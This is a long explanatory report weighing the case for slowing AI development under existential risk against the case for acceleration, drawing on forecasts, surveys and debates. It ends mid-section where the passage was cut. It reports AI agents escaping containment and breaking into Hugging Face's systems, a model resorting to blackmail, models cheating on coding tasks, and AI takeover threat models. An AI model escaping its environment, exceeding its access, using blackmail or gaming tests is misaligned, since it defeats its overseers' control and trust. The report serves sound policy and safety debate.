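# Slowing AI when existential risk is high, and funding safety work that advances capabilities

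## Speed, risk and timelines: what the dispute is about

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could one day kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity, but they disagree about how fast the work should go. Some want governments and companies to slow AI down, including some who expect the dangerous systems to be decades away. Others share the fear but think delay would do little good, or would do harm. The dispute is also about money. Donors have paid for research and for whole companies in the name of safety, and some of that work has made AI more powerful, so anyone who wants AI to arrive later also has to decide whom to fund and whom to hire.

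### The terms

Existential risk is the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warns of an "AI takeover". BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) explains this as AI overpowering governments and making decisions that humans used to make. If nobody could ever reverse that, it would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

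Capabilities are what AI systems can do. Alignment is getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* recounts an incident in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in took a good deal of capability, and it was a failure of alignment because nobody wanted it done. A more capable agent with the same fault would have been worse.

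Acceleration is anything that makes a given level of capability arrive earlier than it otherwise would. Suppose a team publishes a training method that saves every AI company two years of work. The team has brought later systems forward by roughly two years if nobody else was close to finding the method, but by only a week if a rival would have published it a week later.

Timelines are estimates of when AI will match or exceed humans at most important work. A timeline such as "an even chance by 2035" is incomplete unless the forecaster specifies the event. Many name artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the term has no settled meaning. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts about systems better at scientific and technical research than the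 best human scientists, a standard that doesn't require the ability to do manual work such as cutting hair.

### Four quantities that people run together

An argument about speed usually contains four separate estimates:

- how likely catastrophe is if AI develops on its present course (call it *p*);
- how much one extra year of preparation would lower that likelihood (*d*);
- what a year of delay costs, for instance in deaths from diseases that AI would have helped to cure (*c*, as a share of the value of a good future);
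- when powerful AI arrives.

Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and expect powerful AI in 2040. Ana thinks safety research makes steady progress. She estimates that an extra year would cut the risk from 20% to 18%, and that waiting would lose 0.2% of the value of a good future. Ben thinks researchers will learn little about dangerous systems until they have some to study. He estimates that the extra year would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and lose 1% of the value of a good future.

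If a future without catastrophe is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0, both expect 0.80 on the present schedule. With a year's delay, Ana expects 0.82 × 0.998, or about 0.818, and Ben expects 0.801 × 0.99, or about 0.793. So Ana wants the delay and Ben opposes it, although they agree on how large the risk is and when it will come.

In general, a year of delay is worthwhile when (1 − *p* + *d*)(1 − *c*) is greater than 1 − *p*, which is approximately *d* > *c*(1 − *p*) when *c* is small. A larger *p* strengthens the case for delay, because a good future is less likely, so less is lost by postponing it, and because there is more risk for preparation to remove. But somebody who puts the risk at 50% and believes that preparation achieves nothing has no reason to wait. The arrival date is not in the inequality, but it can affect the other terms, because a year gained long before the dangerous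 systems exist may improve safety more or less than a year gained just before.

People whose timelines differ by about a decade can both want AI development slowed. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, yet he favours a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The forecasters of the AI Futures Project expect the decisive steps in 2027, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call for a pause or a much slower pace. Risk estimates can also depend on how fast AI is built, which a single figure leaves out. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could,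 and he hopes that precautions will lower the figure.

### The two questions, and who holds what

Should governments and companies slow AI down? And if they should, what ought safety money and safety jobs to support?

The second question is awkward because safety work can also speed up AI development. Christiano, who later led alignment at OpenAI, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Wiblin, introducing Christiano's lectures, credits RLHF with making ChatGPT possible. An increase in capabilities that safety work causes as a side effect is called a capability externality. People dispute how large that side effect was for RLHF and whether the safety gain was worth it.

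People who would slow AI argue that delay gives us more time to learn how to control it, whether the dangerous systems are two years away or thirty. Advocates of speed respond that delay means more deaths and less prosperity, and some of them doubt that anyone would use the time well. Others would slow down only if other developers did too, because a careful developer who stops alone may lose the lead to a careless one. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument about countries in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

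On funding safety work that advances capabilities, one camp argues that safety researchers must work with the strongest models, and sometimes build them, even if some of what they learn makes models stronger. Critics want funders to refuse any project that speeds capabilities more than it helps safety. A related dispute is whether to choose staff and grantees partly for their views on how fast AI should advance. Supporters do not want safety money to train the next founder of a company intent on acceleration. Opponents fear an echo chamber that excludes or distrusts dissent and so never corrects its members' shared errors.

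### How fast capabilities are growing in late 2026

The closest outside look at the pace of AI progress came out on 5 November 2026. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent about eleven weeks with internal data and staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. Its researchers guessed that most of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

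These figures warrant caution. METR warned that the acceleration might be confined to well-specified tasks, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and the data cover only one company. Staff using the strongest internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, but these answers came from informal polls and interviews, and the company's overall progress had only doubled. Outsiders also cannot check much of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could accelerate other developers. If that is right, even an audit of acceleration can have a capability externality.

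Ramez Naam, a critic of the fast forecasts, writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show the tasks companies actually give AI are messier than benchmark tasks. He also reports that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than popular forecasts implied. He had little or no Anthropic data, while METR's study covers only Anthropic. His findings and METR's could both be true if AI is improving quickly at tasks with a clear score and more slowly at others. A great deal would then depend on what share of AI research consists of tasks with a clear score.

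### How far the forecasts diverge

The AI Futures Project has published revisions to its forecasts, which show how much a forecast can move. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated programmer (the date by which he thinks it is as likely as not to have arrived) from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. Then METR's report appeared, and within days the whole team expected a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, meaning a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Eli Lifland's median for this had been about 2030. Even the most aggressive version of the team's model had given less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer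 from METR's figures.

A forecast that shifts by three years, largely because of one heavily redacted report, was never very firm, and it may shift again. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new date is somewhat too early and puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also thinks that anyone surprised by METR's findings should have updated months earlier.

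Other forecasters are much further apart. Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, debated Kokotajlo on a podcast in late November. Patel (2026) writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the two agreed more than the host expected. Both thought that even the lower of their probabilities called for a serious plan. Christiano had appeared on the same podcast eleven days earlier. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he urges AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and methods from theft.

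The forecasts in the table concern different events, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | AI replaces a company's human AI researchers | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
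| Paul Christiano (Patel) | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown | November 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (Patel) | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | November 2026 |
| Ege Erdil (Patel) | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | November 2026 |
| Ege Erdil (Patel) | Full automation | Median 2040 | November 2026 |
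| Toby Ord (Wiblin) | AI that could take over the world and at least doubles the pace of science | Median 2038 | July 2026 |
| 59 leaders in existential-risk work | AI able to automate over 90% of the jobs of 2025, manual ones included | Median 2033 | February 2026 |

Several of the shortest forecasts assume that nobody slows down on purpose, which is now open to some doubt. Anthropic has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a metric for a coordinated slowdown, as Kahn reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (2026).

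### How large the safety field thinks the risk is

The 59 people in the last row of the table answered a survey before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. They also estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine respondents said 70% or more. The question did not mention AI, so the answers include nuclear war and any other cause. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought would not necessarily make the future bad.

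The survey's respondents chose to work on existential risk, and most of them presumably thought it was serious before they started. Their answers are good evidence of what the field's leaders think, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is. Research on catastrophic AI risk often meets with scepticism, even from experts, as Field notes.

Individual estimates vary in size and in what they measure. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026).

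Survey respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). The questions covered the size of the risk, the date of AGI and where resources should go, but not how much an extra year would lower the risk, which is the number on which Ana and Ben differed. One respondent wrote in that a slowdown or pause deserved its own category and "much more" effort than it was getting.

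## The case for slowing AI even if powerful AI is far off

A person can want AI slowed down without having any idea when the dangerous systems will arrive. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Preparation would make that less likely.
3. Preparation takes calendar time. Researchers have to wait for one another's results and governments have to pass laws, and extra money speeds these things up only so far.
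4. So anything that brings powerful AI forward, without speeding up the preparation by as much, raises the risk.

The argument for slowing AI doesn't assume a date for powerful AI. If powerful AI arrives a year early, there is one less year to prepare, whether it was expected in 2030 or 2060. The date may affect how much that year is worth, depending on further assumptions.

The risk doesn't have to be large either. Some opponents of acceleration put it as low as 1 in 1,000 and are very unsure about timelines. Suppose a year of preparation removes a twentieth of whatever risk remains. Accelerating AI by a year would then add 1 in 20,000 to the chance of catastrophe, or 400,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive. The four steps show only that acceleration adds expected deaths of this kind, not whether they outweigh the lives lost by waiting.

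### What people would do with the extra time

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people worried about AI had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed trying to stop others from building a dangerous one as hopelessly ambitious. Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Her definition of slowing down includes reducing the general speed of progress, moving people and money from risky research to other research, and halting a category of work until its developers can be confident it is safe.

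She gives four reasons why even a year or two of delay would help. Safety research and policy work would continue. Relations between countries change often, so an agreement that is impossible this year may be possible next year. Public opinion can also change fast, as it did in February 2020, and a worried public might allow a longer delay. Finally, she would rather face doom after a couple of years of random events than today. An extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, and people need to use only a tiny fraction of that time well for the delay to help.

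Most of these reasons have nothing to do with alignment research, so they would still apply if alignment turned out to be too hard to solve in time. But they depend on how high the risk already is. If catastrophe is nearly certain, almost any change in circumstances is an improvement, but if its probability is 5%, a political shift has more room to raise the risk than to lower it, and a year of random events would not obviously help. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Grace said that her last rough calculation put the chance of AI destroying the world at 19%, and that she would perhaps go higher now.

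Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want a delay much longer than a year or two. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a long global ban on advanced AI development. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* they propose using the delay, possibly several decades, to make people much more intelligent through biotechnology, and leaving those people to work out how to control a superintelligence. They don't expect today's scientists to use the time well, because scientists work by trial and error and may get only one try. They don't want a permanent ban and doubt one is possible, since researchers would probably find more efficient ways to build AI eventually, or somebody would get round the controls.

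MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* is just as pessimistic about ordinary research. MIRI expects that even a well-funded crash programme would fail to find adequate solutions.

This plan is demanding because the ban has to hold until the biotechnology is ready, and the case for such a long ban depends on alignment being extremely hard. According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Someone who thinks alignment is hard but within reach of today's researchers shares Grace's reasons for wanting more time, but has much less reason to want decades.

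### Acting without a forecast

Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know when smarter-than-human AI will arrive. In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, they write that it may be near or a decade away, but argue that the evidence of danger already justifies an aggressive international response. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first test was six years away.

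Yudkowsky and Soares also list forecasts that put AI progress too late. In 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. In 2022 they expected it in 2037, and in 2023 they expected it in 2033. Superforecasters, people who consistently win forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares chose these cases to make a point, and the cases all err in the same direction, but they show that the expected time until an AI milestone can shorten quickly.

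*Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* concludes that nobody should wait for clearer signs, because AI might become able to automate AI research inside one company with no warning to anyone outside. It likens humanity to someone sprinting towards a cliff edge in the dark and fog.

Uncertainty about when dangerous AI will arrive is a reason to slow down only for people who think it could arrive soon. Someone certain that it was thirty years away could safely continue at full speed for a while. Unlike the four steps, this argument depends on timelines, because it needs a real chance that the date is near, which few people can honestly rule out. Ord writes in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that nobody should be sure, since there isn't enough evidence to pin it down.

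### How much one year is worth

The numbers here are an illustration, and nobody has measured anything like them. Suppose that if powerful AI arrives *T* years from now, the risk of catastrophe at that point is

50% × e^(−0.05*T*).

If AI arrived today, the risk would be 50%. Each year of preparation removes about 5% of the remaining risk, so the risk halves roughly every 14 years.

| Powerful AI arrives in | Risk at arrival | Risk added by arriving then instead of a year later |
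|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 38.9% | 1.9 percentage points |
| Year 10 | 30.3% | 1.5 |
| Year 20 | 18.4% | 0.9 |
| Year 30 | 11.2% | 0.5 |
| Year 50 | 4.1% | 0.2 |

On this assumption, accelerating AI by a year does about three and a half times as much harm if AI is 5 years away as if it is 30 years away. Long timelines weaken the case for slowing AI, but they don't remove it. The half a percentage point at year 30 is still five times the total risk estimated by someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000.

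Uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive raises the expected loss from accelerating it. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to year 30 and a 20% chance to year 5. The expected loss from a year's acceleration is then 0.8 points, 50% more than if they were certain of year 30. People with a long median forecast can therefore underestimate the loss if they consider only their median.

The way preparation reduces risk over time matters as much as the date AI arrives. If each year of preparation removed one percentage point until the risk reached zero, a year would be worth the same whether AI was 5 years away or 30. The hope that Yudkowsky and Soares place in biotechnology implies a different pattern. Suppose the risk stays at 95% until researchers with enhanced intelligence take over the work, then falls to 20%, and that they are equally likely to take over in any year between year 20 and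 year 40. If AI arrived in year 5 instead of year 6, the risk would be the same, because these researchers would not be ready in either year. Losing a year between years 20 and 40 would raise the risk by 3.75 points on average. Somebody who believed this would worry more about small accelerations if AI was far off than if it was close. They might also think a short delay worthless, which helps to explain why Yudkowsky and Soares ask for such a long one.

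The risk curve can also be flat. If people learn nothing by waiting and waiting changes nothing else that matters, the risk is the same in every year, and slowing AI does not reduce it at any date.

### Arrival date and pace

It's possible to change the date when powerful AI arrives without changing how fast AI improves as it approaches and passes the dangerous level, and vice versa. Ben, in the previous section's example, thought that researchers would learn little about dangerous systems until they had some to study. For someone like him, the useful time starts when AI first shows the dangerous behaviour in a weak form and ends when AI could take over. Let *D* be the length of that period in years, and suppose (again only as an illustration) that the risk is 50% × e^(−0.3*D*).

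The risk is 27% when *D* is two years and 37% when *D* is one year. Moving the whole period from the 2030s to the 2050s does not change the risk, because the arrival date does not enter the calculation. But a speed-up that cuts the period from two years to one raises the risk by almost ten percentage points.

On this view, faster progress today does no harm if it only makes the dangerous period start sooner, and it may even do some good. One argument for speed that Grace finds plausible is that using each advance as soon as it is possible makes progress smoother, so no group can get far ahead of the others and people have a more accurate idea of what AI can do. The concern is anything that shortens the dangerous period, such as an overhang, in which unused computing power builds up and then allows a sudden jump.

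The length of the dangerous period is uncertain. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that a steady trend, such as METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, doesn't guarantee a gradual transition. They note that nuclear fission also happens on a continuum, but a reaction peters out if each neutron yields less than one new neutron on average, and keeps growing if it yields more than one. According to Wiblin, Ord thinks AI's ability to improve itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. If Ord is right, people will have longer to study the systems that matter.

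Some proposals target the pace of AI development as well as the date. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries scaling up slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. That could help under either formula, whereas a scheme that only postponed the start of the race would help under just the first.

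### Whether early safety work is any use

If powerful AI is decades away, the years lost to acceleration may be ones in which safety researchers couldn't have done much anyway. Ord considered this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), starting from a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done so far ahead was worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later. Because of what he calls nearsightedness, early researchers might pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, duplicate what others were going to do anyway, or labour over something that later tools would make easy.

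Other kinds of work gain from an early start. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, the sooner somebody corrects it the better. Ord thought that an hour spent early on drawing people into the field could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to proceed in stages that build on each other, though he was least certain about how many years this required. An early year may therefore be better spent building up the people and institutions who will have to solve the technical problem than trying to solve it.

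This affects how much a slowdown helps. If every developer paused for a year now and then carried on as before, the world would gain a year with today's AI but no extra time with nearly dangerous systems. As a rough illustration using Ord's factor of ten, suppose a year with today's systems removes 1% of the remaining risk and a year with nearly dangerous ones removes 10%. If the risk is 40%, pausing for a year now would lower it by 0.4 percentage points, while pausing for a year just before systems become dangerous would lower it by 4.

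That is a good reason to save a slowdown for later, if people can have only one. The essay series *Slowing AI* points out that if leading companies use up their lead over rivals now, they can't use it again near the end. Grace mentions the same objection and thinks it could go either way. In her interview with Hear This Idea, she doubted that a company on the verge of dangerous AI would pause at the ideal moment, or for long. She also rejected the idea that each slowdown uses up a fixed stock of goodwill, since a successful early slowdown would give people practice and show that slowing down is possible, which might make the next one easier.

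She added that slowing AI should be easier while it is still unclear who would make a fortune from AI the following year. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Soares and Yudkowsky write that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all announced plans to spend $75 billion to $100 billion on AI data centres in 2025, so many people already know what they would lose from a slowdown.

Grace's evidence that restraint is possible comes from other technologies. In the 1970s, biologists were putting cancer-causing genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, when some of them realised that the modified bacteria might spread between people. They called for a moratorium and got one, although many colleagues objected. A conference at Asilomar in California then set rules for each class of experiment and, as Grace recalls it, prohibited the most dangerous class. Her other examples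 include human cloning and strep A vaccines, which the US Food and Drug Administration barred from human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. A technology can also be delayed without anyone trying to slow it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

The cases show that societies often hold back valuable technologies, but they are weaker evidence that societies hold back the right ones. Strep A was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide, by Grace's figure, and she isn't sure the experiments that led to Asilomar were dangerous. She thinks even ignorant regulation would slow AI, because obstructing something takes far less understanding than making it run well. But rules that clumsy could slow safety research just as much. AI would then arrive later with nobody better prepared, and the fourth step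 of the argument would fail.

### Whether a speed-up today lasts

People with long timelines have another reason to doubt that speeding up AI now does much harm. The speed-up may disappear before powerful AI arrives.

Suppose powerful AI needs both good enough algorithms and cheap enough computing power, and arrives when the later of the two is ready. If the algorithms would be ready in 2050 and the computing power in 2055, a discovery that brings the algorithms forward by two years doesn't change when powerful AI arrives. If the algorithms would be ready several years after the computing power, the same discovery brings it forward by the full two years. If there is a 30% chance that algorithms will be the bottleneck, a one-year algorithmic speed-up brings powerful AI forward by about 0.3 years on average. Under the first formula, with AI about 30 years away, that adds roughly 0.16 percentage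 points of risk, instead of the 0.54 that a full year would add.

The effect of a slowdown can disappear in the same way. Grace described this worry on the Hear This Idea podcast before GPT-5 came out. If cheaper hardware is what drives progress, a company that declines to train its next model hasn't slowed progress, but only kept people from seeing what AI could already do. Her essay also describes the reverse argument, made by people who favour speed. They argue that if spending on hardware can grow only so fast, pushing ahead now means slower progress later, which gives the world more time with AI that is advanced enough to be informative but too weak to be catastrophic. Grace knew of no analysis that settled the question, but tentatively guessed that some attempts to slow AI in the near term are worth making.

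A new method's head start also has longer to fade when powerful AI is far off, because other teams have decades to find the same method. Other speed-ups could grow over that time. For example, if a product attracts investment in AI, the money pays for chips and researchers, which bring the next product sooner. It also leads to new chip factories, which ease the hardware limits that would otherwise have offset the gains from a better algorithm. People who expect powerful AI in the 2050s therefore have less reason to object to a single new technique than to something that permanently increases the money and computing power going into AI.

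## The case for faster AI

Some people who expect powerful AI to be decades away want it sooner. In April 2025 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected artificial general intelligence in 2045 or later, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), and they had just started Mechanize with Matthew Barnett to speed up the automation of all work. They make four independent arguments: that delay harms people alive now, that nobody has good evidence for an AI takeover, that full automation will happen regardless of who builds it, and that AI spreading through the economy is safer than a sudden leap inside one company.

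### What delay costs people alive today

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) admit that automating all labour would probably make wages collapse, perhaps to less than a person needs to survive. They expect most people to end up much richer anyway, because people also receive income from property and from the state. They compare the future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens get pensions of at least $5,700 a month. Robots and digital workers would do the migrants' work, and humans would live like the citizens. If US GDP grew tenfold, which they call very conservative, and tax revenue grew with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They also think medicine might reverse ageing within our lifetimes.

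They expect governments to share this wealth because social spending in developed countries has risen for a century, to between 15% and 35% of GDP. But governments needed their citizens' labour throughout that century, and Keller points out in *Water Above the Ocean* that a government that no longer depends on it may not treat them well. Barnett and colleagues concede that people without capital might starve. They call the risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies, but most people live in other countries. A cure for cancer would still be worth having in a badly governed country.

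Erdil said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that each year of delay might lead to the deaths of 100 million people alive today, or even 200 million. That looks too high. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, and although the number will rise as the population ages, 200 million is far beyond it. Still, 60 million is about 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if AI would prevent all those deaths, and only the deaths of people now living count, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. In the first section's example, Ana's two-point reduction would justify the delay, but Ben's tenth of a point would not.

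Like Ben, Erdil and Besiroglu aren't sure that slowing down lowers the risk, because they think alignment research depends on large amounts of computing power. Erdil thinks researchers limited to 2016 computing budgets would have made none of the discoveries that have since proved useful. When Dwarkesh Patel, the host and an investor in Mechanize, asked whether speed makes AI safer or makes no difference to safety, Erdil said it makes no difference.

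His example is weaker than it sounds. Researchers published RLHF in 2017, on budgets not much larger than those of 2016, though its usefulness became clear only with bigger models. If AI development paused today, researchers would still have current models, which already misbehave in ways worth studying.

Erdil also doubts that anyone can predictably improve the distant future. He recalled that the British government expected bombing to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties in the first weeks of the Second World War, more than it caused in the country in all six years. This is a fair warning about detailed plans, but a tenfold economy and an end to ageing are also forecasts. And people can worry about a catastrophe that could kill people alive today without looking a thousand years ahead.

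### Jaime Sevilla's hundred years

Jaime Sevilla co-founded Epoch AI, the research group where Mechanize's founders used to work. He has since become more sceptical of AI risk, and in 2025 he gave personal reasons for wanting AI sooner. He wants it to benefit him, his friends and his family, and it might matter a great deal for some of his older relatives whether AI-driven growth comes in 10 years or 20.

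He also wrote that he would refuse to wait 100 years even if waiting cut the chance that AI is ultimately bad for the world from 15% to 1%, since everyone he knows would probably be dead by then, though he would seriously consider waiting if it cut the risk by a factor of 100. He did not think anyone was likely to face such a choice.

On a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by what it does to people who exist now, Sevilla is right to refuse. Going ahead gives them an 85% chance of a good outcome, and almost none of them would live through a century's delay to see the safer one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built a detailed model of timing on this view. On an impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, waiting looks well worthwhile, because it raises the chance of a good future from 85% to 99% and delays that future by only one century out of what might be millions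 of years. Sevilla's factor of 100 doesn't fit either view very well, because it would bring the risk down to 0.15%, less than one percentage point below the 1% he had just turned down.

Some critics objected that a person whose work affects everyone shouldn't favour his own relatives. But Sevilla can't speed up AI for his relatives alone, so in practice he is favouring people alive now over people who come later. A better objection is that people alive now don't all want advanced AI to arrive at the same time. A woman of 80 may well die in the next ten years, while her ten-year-old great-grandson almost certainly won't, and he has far more to lose if haste leads to a catastrophe.

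We also can't infer much about short delays from Sevilla's refusal. Cutting the risk by 14 points over 100 years averages only 0.14 points a year. Someone with the same values could turn that down and still accept Ana's two points for one year.

### Whether AI would take over

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, who compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and nobody could have predicted from this that we would love ice cream. In the same way, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, a company might train an AI to be helpful and get one that wants something quite different. They claim that if that AI became much more powerful than us, it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its goal.

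Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can only adjust the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's models, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think this is more like upbringing, which has fairly predictable results. A child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

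This is a good objection to the analogy, but it doesn't show that developers will get the motives they intend. A child praised for honesty may come to value it, or may only learn not to get caught, and the parents can't tell which until the child has something to gain by lying. Training can leave developers with the same doubt about an AI's motives.

Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of what they call alien drives, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues respond that all of this behaviour is human and rare. But human motives can still be dangerous. When Erdil compared AI cheating to students finding the answer key on the back of the test, Patel replied that Cortés and the people who ran the East India Company were human too.

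Besiroglu argued that different values don't by themselves cause wars, because fighting is wasteful and two sides that know each other's strength can usually do better by negotiating. Patel objected that humans might negotiate away their control of the world because they knew they would lose a fight. Besiroglu thought a peaceful outcome like this was much less worrying. Erdil said he would be surprised if biological humans were still making all the important decisions in a million years, with or without AI.

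The founders therefore differ from people like Christiano partly about values, and better evidence about alignment would not settle that part of the disagreement. Many people would call a permanent, peaceful loss of human control over the future an existential catastrophe, but Besiroglu thinks it could make us much richer. Zvi, in *You Better Mechanize*, thought Besiroglu and Erdil were clearly happy to give AI control of nearly all real resources. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, is harsher and accuses the founders of thinking it good if almost any AI with goals succeeds us.

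### What would change each side's mind

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that nobody can test the prediction of catastrophe. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that weren't in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say this proves little, because a model trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its goals. Barnett and colleagues compare that to suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office of trying to poison everyone. But we know a lot about why people bring cookies, and the coworker wasn't trained to look generous through thousands of corrections. A model's friendliness is therefore weaker evidence of good intentions than the coworker's, but it is still some evidence.

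Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares add that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. An amateur can't guess the moves of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, but knows that it will win. Critics reply that chess has two opposed sides and a clear definition of winning, while people still disagree about whether AI and humanity will be opponents.

But Yudkowsky and Soares say that cases such as the blackmail are just what their theory predicts. If bad behaviour supports the theory, good behaviour must count against it, at least a little. Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. Humans have done almost every bad thing imaginable, so it's hard to think of an AI misdeed that they couldn't attribute to human drives.

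Barnett and colleagues don't list what would change their minds, but their arguments suggest they should worry more if AI agents often schemed against their users in ordinary work, if new models were harder to correct than old ones, or if capabilities jumped too fast for anyone to fix problems along the way. By their own reasoning, Yudkowsky and Soares should worry less if researchers could identify a model's motives directly and use them to predict what it did in unfamiliar situations, or if developers consistently managed to correct AIs that had a real chance to resist.

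The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows why it would help to agree on such tests beforehand. The break-in counts against the founders' claim that models have become dramatically more controllable with each version. But people noticed it and could respond, which is how trial and error is meant to work. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a more capable agent would have hidden its tracks.

They also believe that humanity gets only one try, since nobody can correct a superintelligence with the goal of killing us. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between AI that people can correct and AI that they can't. They compare AI to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but can't conquer the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, in which developers can find and fix faults. Even a gradual path includes a first moment when AI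 could defeat humanity, but a long middle stage would make people better prepared for it.

This argument supports the founders' optimism more than their case for moving fast, because acceleration could shorten the middle stage and leave less time for each correction.

They do have a good case that Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident than their evidence allows. That could lower a 95% risk estimate a lot without making the risk negligible. In an online discussion, Barnett put his own estimate for this century below 20%, which could mean far below. Grace's last estimate was also below 20%, but she wants AI slowed down.

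### If automation is coming anyway

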